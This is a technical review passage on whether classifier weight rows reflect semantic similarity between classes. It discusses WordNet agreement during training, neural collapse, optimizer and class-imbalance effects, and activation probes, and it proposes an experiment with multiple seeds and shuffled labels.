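In *Inspecting Training Dynamics of Similarity Development in Supervised Vision Networks*, Filus and Żarski (2025) tracked the last-layer rows of six networks through 400 epochs of training on Mini-ImageNet. After each epoch, they compared the cosines between classes with a WordNet measure based on the number of steps between two words.

Agreement with WordNet rose quickly in roughly the first 25 epochs, while accuracy kept improving for 50 to 100 epochs. After five epochs, the class similarities in ResNet18 already formed two large blocks, one of animals and one of manufactured objects. A vision transformer took longer but had almost the same structure by epoch 200. Since the two networks have different designs, the structure probably comes from the images and labels rather than an accident of training.

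The size of the agreement is hard to interpret because Filus and Żarski rescaled both sets of similarities to run from 0 to 1 and then took the cosine between them. Two unrelated lists of numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1 would score 0.75 on this measure, though their ordinary correlation would be near zero. The rise during training is more informative, because the random starting weights provide a baseline.

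With 100 classes, the average cosine between the classes' rows must be −0.01 if the rows are centred and equally long, however similar some of the classes are. An average close to 0 therefore doesn't show that the networks tend to make the rows perpendicular, which is how Filus and Żarski interpret it. If the average cosine is about 0, the average row is only about a tenth as long as a typical row, so the rows have little in common and centring would lower the cosines by only about 0.01. Not centring the rows probably did little harm here, but it could do much more in a sparse classifier, where the absolute penalty selects a version of the table that isn't centred.

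After the early peak, agreement with WordNet fell slightly, and so did the cosines between the most similar classes. This may be because training pushes easily confused classes apart more strongly than others. In the toy example, a picture of a dog pushes cat's row away with a factor of 0.435 and truck's with a factor of only 0.028. In the extreme case, known as neural collapse, all classes end up equally dissimilar.

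### Do networks confuse the classes with similar weights?

Filus and Żarski also compared the cosines with each network's mistakes. The cosines and mistakes agreed most closely at around epoch 25, and the networks continued to confuse mainly classes with similar rows. Filus and colleagues found that their similarity trees explained more of the mistakes in networks whose trees scored higher on WordNet, but this trend is based on only eight networks.

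Confusions between classes are a weak test of what the weights mean, because those same weights help produce the confusions. If two classes have nearly the same weights, their logits will be close on every image, apart from any difference in bias. The network will then almost inevitably confuse them on some images, even if the classes have nothing in common outside the network.

The comparison of mistakes with WordNet avoids this circularity. Filus and Żarski ordered all the classes by their similarity to the correct one and found where the network's wrong answer fell in that order. Late in training, the wrong answer was about a quarter of the way down on average, whereas random mistakes would average halfway. The networks' mistakes therefore reflect similarity in meaning to some extent.

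*Computing Class Hierarchies from Classifiers* (2021) builds class hierarchies from confusions between classes instead of weights. It criticises another confusion-based method's hierarchy as hard to justify. That criticism again relies on a person's sense of which classes belong together.

### Which outside standard?

Low agreement with WordNet may mean that WordNet is the wrong standard. *NBDT* argues that a bird is closer to a cat than to a plane in WordNet, since both are animals, but looks more like a plane because both appear against the sky. By that argument, a network with similar weights for bird and plane has learned a real similarity between photographs of the two.

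*Inducing a hierarchy for multi-class classification problems* (2021) gives some evidence that visual groups can be more useful. CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs, comes with its 100 classes already grouped, but whales, sharks and dolphins are not all in the same group. Grouping classes by their average data often puts these animals together. A classifier that first chose a group and then a class within it did better with the data-based groups than with the official ones. The data-based groups scored 1.58 on the study's measure of learning efficiency, where 1 means no gain over a classifier without groups. Random groups of the same sizes also seemed to help, scoring 1.21.

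### Evidence from other measures of importance

Methods that don't compare weights can also test whether similar classes share units. Wang and colleagues looked for paths through a vision transformer, choosing one unit in each layer. They scored each path by raising all its units together from zero to their actual values and adding up how the probability of the correct class responded. Setting the chosen units to zero lowered accuracy by 2.4 points in one network and 26.5 in another, which was more than the drop for paths chosen by either of two other methods.

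For each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, Wang and colleagues found the paths for 50 images and counted how often each unit appeared in them. In the smaller networks, the counts for each class form a table of 12 layers by 3,072 units. They compared the tables of different classes by cosine similarity and found that classes with similar meanings had similar tables.

Unlike NeuroView's proposal, this method covers units in every layer and accounts for their effect on the output. But the evidence consists of examples for a few randomly chosen classes. The figures show some of the 5% most similar and 5% least similar classes to each, and the reader judges whether the groups make sense. The cosines also need centring, for a different reason from the softmax one. The counts can't be negative, so units that appear in the paths of nearly every class make all classes look alike.

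Selvaraju, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2018), in *Choose Your Neuron*, measured a unit's importance to a class by the gradient, or how much the class's logit changes for a small change in the unit's activation. They ranked the units in the last convolutional layer of a VGG-16 trained on animal photographs, and compared the rankings between images. Over 10,000 images, the rank correlation averaged 0.817 for two images of the same class and 0.076 for images of different classes.

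The figure of 0.817 shows that a class relies on much the same units from one image to the next. It would be exactly 1 for units that feed a linear classifier directly, because the gradient there is the weight itself. The figure of 0.076 is an average over all pairs of classes, most of which aren't closely related, so it could be this low even if related animals share units. If one of the dataset's 50 species had a correlation of 0.6 with each of two close relatives, this would add only about 0.02 to its average over the other 49. Selvaraju and colleagues would have to report the related pairs separately to show whether related species share units.

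The waterfall unit that Zhou and colleagues removed also mattered for fountains and hot springs, which is more direct evidence that similar classes can depend on the same unit in the same direction.

### A test that would settle the claim

Testing Barberan and colleagues' claim would require an all-unit classifier with enough classes. Places10 has only ten, which gives 45 pairs, while 100 classes would give 4,950. The test could go as follows:

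1. Choose the outside standards before looking at any weights. WordNet could serve for meaning, and people's judgements of photographs for appearance.
2. Train the same network about ten times with different random seeds.
3. In each run, multiply the weights by the units' standard deviations, centre the rows and calculate the cosine for every pair of classes.
4. Calculate the rank correlation between these cosines and each outside standard.
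5. Shuffle the class names many times and repeat step 4, to see how high the correlation gets by chance.

Shuffling the names is necessary because the pairs aren't independent. With 100 classes, each row appears in 99 pairs, so one unusual row can affect many cosines.

Training with several seeds matters because a single run can't show whether a similarity comes from the classes or from chance in training. In *NeuroView-RNN*, changing only the starting values changed which time steps were important. Units don't correspond between runs, but researchers can still compare the cosines because every run produces one for the same pair of classes. If class 5 is closest to class 16 in all ten runs, the similarity is real, even if it comes from different units each time.

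The same runs could test the other meanings of the claim. Researchers could check whether similar classes have closer layer profiles than dissimilar ones in the same network. They could also count how many of the top 20 units two classes have in common, then remove those units and see whether the classifier gets worse at both classes. Calculating the cosines separately for each layer would show where any similarity arises. Early layers might group classes by colour and later ones by kind of object, and a single cosine over all 2,752 columns would mix the two.

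Even if similar classes have similar weights, the similarity could come from the image backgrounds, as with the blue edges that airplanes and ships shared in ml4a's pixel classifier. Training on images with the backgrounds removed would show how much of the similarity comes from the objects.

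## Can training remove the similarity between classes from the weights?

Training can remove much of the similarity between classes from a network's last-layer weights if it continues long after the network has stopped making mistakes on the training images. The row of weights for dog may then differ as much from the row for cat as from the row for truck, even though the network still responds to dogs and cats in similar ways.

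### Neural collapse

A network that classifies every training image correctly can still lower its loss by giving the correct classes higher probabilities. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, studied this last phase and found four changes in the last layer, which they called neural collapse:

1. The activations for training images of the same class gather at the class's mean.
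2. The class means, measured from the overall mean, approach equal lengths and equal angles, as far apart as possible.
3. Each class weight vector becomes proportional to its class's mean.
4. The classifier comes to choose the class whose mean is nearest to the image's activations.

"Prevalence of neural collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training" (Papyan, Han and Donoho, 2020) reports results from 480 networks of three kinds (VGG, ResNet and DenseNet), trained for 300 or 350 epochs on seven image datasets ranging from handwritten digits to ImageNet. During training, the cosines between class weight vectors moved towards −1/(C − 1), where C is the number of classes. When the vectors have equal lengths, centring them already forces the average cosine to this value, but in a fully collapsed network every pair of classes has it.

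The toy rows for dog and cat have a cosine of 0.96 with each other, and each has a cosine of −0.99 with truck's row. After a full collapse, all three cosines would be −0.5. If a picture of a dog then gave dog a logit of 4, cat and truck would both get −2, and the probabilities for dog, cat and truck would be 99.5%, 0.25% and 0.25%. Training pushes cat's row away more strongly than truck's only while cat is the more likely mistake, so here it would push both equally.

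The third change also affects how we read individual units. In a fully collapsed layer, weights and activation patterns agree, because both are proportional to the class means. A pure suppressor has the same mean for every class, so its weight would be zero. It would also have nothing to cancel, because the training images would contain no noise within a class.

### What equal cosines leave open

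Classes with equal cosines can still share units. Here is a collapsed classifier with two units:

| | u1 | u2 |
|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.5 | 0.87 |
| cat | 0.5 | −0.87 |
| truck | −1 | 0 |

The individual weights still group the two animals, even though every pair of rows has the same cosine, −0.5. Unit u1 separates the animals from the truck, and u2 separates the animals from each other. A classifier with three units and the rows (2, −1, −1), (−1, 2, −1) and (−1, −1, 2) has the same cosines, but each class has its own unit. Papyan and colleagues' definition covers both classifiers because it allows any rotation of the arrangement.

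They also argue that a collapsed network is no more likely to confuse one pair of classes than another. This follows from the symmetry of the regions that the classifier assigns to the classes, but mistakes also depend on where new images fall. A blurry image of a dog may fall between the dog and cat means much more often than between the dog and truck means. Papyan and colleagues' ImageNet networks classified only 50% to 64% of test images correctly, which left plenty of mistakes for checking this claim. In Filus and Żarski's experiments, networks trained for 400 epochs still tended to confuse classes with related meanings.

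### When does collapse happen?

Besides long training, collapse normally requires the same number of examples for each class, consistent labels and enough units. Three points can be equally far apart on a flat surface, but four need a third dimension. Each unit provides one dimension, so C classes need at least C − 1 units, and most image networks have more than enough.

In *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model*, Fang, He and colleagues (2021) proved that, with balanced classes and enough dimensions, every best solution to a simplified training problem is fully collapsed. They let the last layer's activations take any values and limited only the average squared size of the activations and of the weights. The problem contains no images, so it has no information that would make dogs more similar to cats than to trucks. The proof shows where training would lead if the earlier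 layers could produce any activations. *Wide Neural Networks Trained with Weight Decay Provably Exhibit Neural Collapse* (2024) gives a proof for complete networks, but they must be wide and end in at least two linear layers.

Weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every step, also seems necessary in practice. Zhao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizer choice matters for the emergence of Neural Collapse*, trained more than 3,900 small image networks and found that the way it is applied matters too. SGD is ordinary gradient descent on small batches of images. Adam, a common training method that scales each weight's step separately, treats weight decay as part of the gradient. AdamW, a variant that is standard for transformers, shrinks the weights in a separate operation. The table shows how three measures of distance from full collapse changed during training for a ResNet9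 on small pictures of clothing.

| Training method | Spread within classes | Unevenness of the class means | Mismatch between weights and means |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | −99.3% | −63.0% | −75.1% |
| Adam | −99.5% | −63.9% | −79.5% |
| AdamW | −97.2% | −32.4% | −45.2% |

The activations clustered around their class means with all three methods. The arrangement of the classes was much less symmetric with AdamW than with the other two, and even with SGD it was well short of perfect symmetry. Perfectly equal cosines are a limit, and real networks will probably get only part of the way there.

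In another comparison, two runs differed only in momentum, the share of each step that carries over to the next. They reached almost identical training loss but ended at considerably different distances from collapse. The cosines between classes can therefore differ between two networks for reasons unrelated to the classes.

Zhao and colleagues also show that SGD with weight decay centres the rows by itself. This happens because weight decay shrinks each column's total and gradient steps do not change it. With a learning rate of 0.1, a weight decay of 0.0005 and no momentum, each step multiplies the total by 0.99995, which halves it about every 14,000 steps. In the AdamW run in the table, the squared size of these totals more than doubled instead. Anyone who compares the classes of a network trained with AdamW should centre the rows first.

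### Rare classes

Training on unbalanced classes can give unrelated classes nearly identical weights. Fang and colleagues trained VGG and ResNet networks on two datasets with ten classes each. They kept all the training images for three, five or seven of the classes and only a fraction for the others. As the rare classes became rarer, the angles between their weight vectors shrank. Beyond a certain ratio of common to rare examples, the rare classes had practically the same weight vector, and the network could no longer tell them apart.

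The simplified problem had predicted this, and for a VGG13 it also predicted the ratio closely. The proof covers only the case in which the ratio grows without limit, so the evidence for a finite threshold comes from numerical solutions and these experiments.

Fang and colleagues explain that the common classes dominate the loss, so training spreads their rows apart and leaves the rare classes' rows close together. If frogs and trucks were both rare, their rows might have a cosine near 1 only because there were few photographs of each. The number of training examples per class is therefore worth checking before interpreting any pair of similar rows. In OntoNotes, a part-of-speech tagging dataset, some tags have more than a hundred times as many words as others.

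### Language models

A language model that predicts the next token is a classifier with one class for each token in its vocabulary. Wu and Papyan (2024), in *Linguistic Collapse*, trained small models with 64 to 1,024 hidden dimensions on simple children's stories containing 29,233 different tokens. Even the widest model could place at most 1,025 classes at equal distances from one another, so full collapse was impossible.

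The other conditions were not met either. Some tokens are far more common than others, the training was short, and the same words can have several correct continuations. For example, more than half of the training sequences begin with "Once upon a time", but a comma follows in only three quarters of those.

Larger models had less spread within each class, as in image networks. The average cosine between class means fell to about 0.001, but the variation between pairs increased, which suggests that the remaining similarity became concentrated in particular pairs of tokens. The class weight vectors didn't become aligned with the class means as model size increased, so neither can be used in place of the other in these models.

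Some similarity should remain however long training lasts. If "dog" and "cat" can follow many of the same sentences, the model has to give both a high probability after them, and similar weight rows are an easy way to do that. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) supports this by analyzing which words follow which contexts. The main factors in that data carry meaning and determine how training arranges word representations.

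Wu and Papyan's largest model had only 205 million parameters, so the amounts they measured may not carry over to today's much larger models. But today's models still have large vocabularies and are still trained on text with ambiguous continuations.

### What survives in the activations

Even in image networks that meet the usual conditions, the activations can keep information that the weights have lost. *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?* (Yang, Steinhardt and Hu, 2023) merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into five labels, such as "airplane or dog" and "cat or ship". By the standard measures, the activations of a ResNet-18 trained on these labels collapsed into five groups. Its classifier had a single row for "airplane or dog", so its weights couldn't distinguish airplanes from dogs.

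The small differences left in the activations could still reveal the original classes. Yang and colleagues split each group into two clusters without using the original labels, then trained a linear classifier to recognise the ten clusters. On test images, the clusters it assigned matched the original classes more than 93% of the time, which is about as accurate as a ResNet-18 trained on all ten classes. The clusters were still visible after 1,000 epochs. A probe can therefore find distinctions that the network's own classifier ignores, because the probe can give large weights to small differences.

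These differences also depended on how similar the classes were. When Yang and colleagues used the official groups of CIFAR-100, bicycles and motorcycles stayed mixed but apart from buses and trains. Crabs and lobsters were also mixed. Classes in randomly chosen groups separated much more clearly.

Yang and colleagues randomly split each CIFAR-10 class into two labels and trained a network on the resulting 20 classes. Full collapse would place the two halves of "dog" as far from each other as from "truck". At the end of training, the halves of a class were still closer to each other than to other classes, though by less than earlier in training. The experiment measured activations rather than weights, so the weight rows may have become more symmetric than the activations did.

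The results also depend on the architecture. With the merged labels, ResNet and DenseNet kept the original classes apart, but VGG did not.

These results describe how training images are arranged, and new images may be more spread out. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that collapse did not occur on test images for a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10. Yang and colleagues cite another study that found collapse extends to test images and even to new classes, so the question remains disputed.

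### Broad categories first

In *Hypernym Bias*, Malashin, Yachnaya and Mullin (2025) found that networks trained on ImageNet learn broad categories before specific ones. Three convolutional networks and a vision transformer came close to their best accuracy on the broad categories in the early epochs. Any task with fewer classes is easier, so Malashin and colleagues compared the WordNet categories with random groups of the same sizes as a control.

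They describe the last phase of training as removing the relationships between classes from the activations. This goes further than Yang and colleagues' results, in which the relationships weakened but survived. Filus and Żarski's measurements of the weights also fit a gradual weakening, since agreement with WordNet peaked early and then fell slightly. The rows for similar classes could therefore be clearly similar at epoch 25 and much less so at epoch 350.

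A reader can use the spread of the cosines between classes to estimate how far collapse has gone. *Test Case Prioritization for DNNs via Neural Collapse Instability* (2026) uses this spread to track collapse. In the toy table, the three cosines have a standard deviation of 0.92, and after a full collapse it would be 0. One small value isn't enough to show collapse, because rows of random numbers also have a small spread, about 0.04 with 512 units. A spread that first rises and then falls during training is better evidence.

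### What happens when every layer feeds the classifier?

The inputs to an all-unit classifier include early layers, whose activations are less likely to collapse. A first-layer unit that responds to green will respond differently to a dog on grass and a dog on a carpet, however long the training lasts. *A Closed Form Depth-Width Law for Neural Collapse in Deep Linear Networks* (2026) notes that in trained networks, the spread within classes relative to the distance between classes falls from layer to layer. *Topological Neural Collapse* (2026) likewise cites earlier work that found a weaker form of collapse in intermediate layers.

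The similarity between classes might therefore remain in the early columns of the weight table and disappear from the later ones. The two-unit classifier above would be an example if u1 were in layer 1 and u2 in layer 2. In layer 1, dog and cat have the same weight, and truck's weight has the opposite sign. In layer 2, dog and cat have opposite weights. Over both layers, every cosine is −0.5, so the usual comparison of whole rows would show no similarity.

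The effect of training should depend on where the classifier comes from. Training a probe doesn't change the activations, so the probe's rows will be symmetric only if the activations and the penalty happen to make them so. In NeuroView, the classifier directly influences every layer during training, which might make early units collapse more than usual. Fang and colleagues' proof doesn't settle whether this happens, because it requires a limit on the average squared size of the activations, whereas NeuroView's sigmoid limits each unit separately to values between 0 and 1.

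Papyan and colleagues measured only the last layer, and none of the other studies tested a classifier that takes input from every layer. Researchers could test whether training removes the similarity from such a classifier's weights by training a NeuroView network well past the point of zero training error and repeating the layer-by-layer comparison of classes at regular intervals. If the weights for dog and cat stayed similar in the columns for early layers but became less similar in those for later layers, Barberan and colleagues' claim about similar classes would hold only for some layers.
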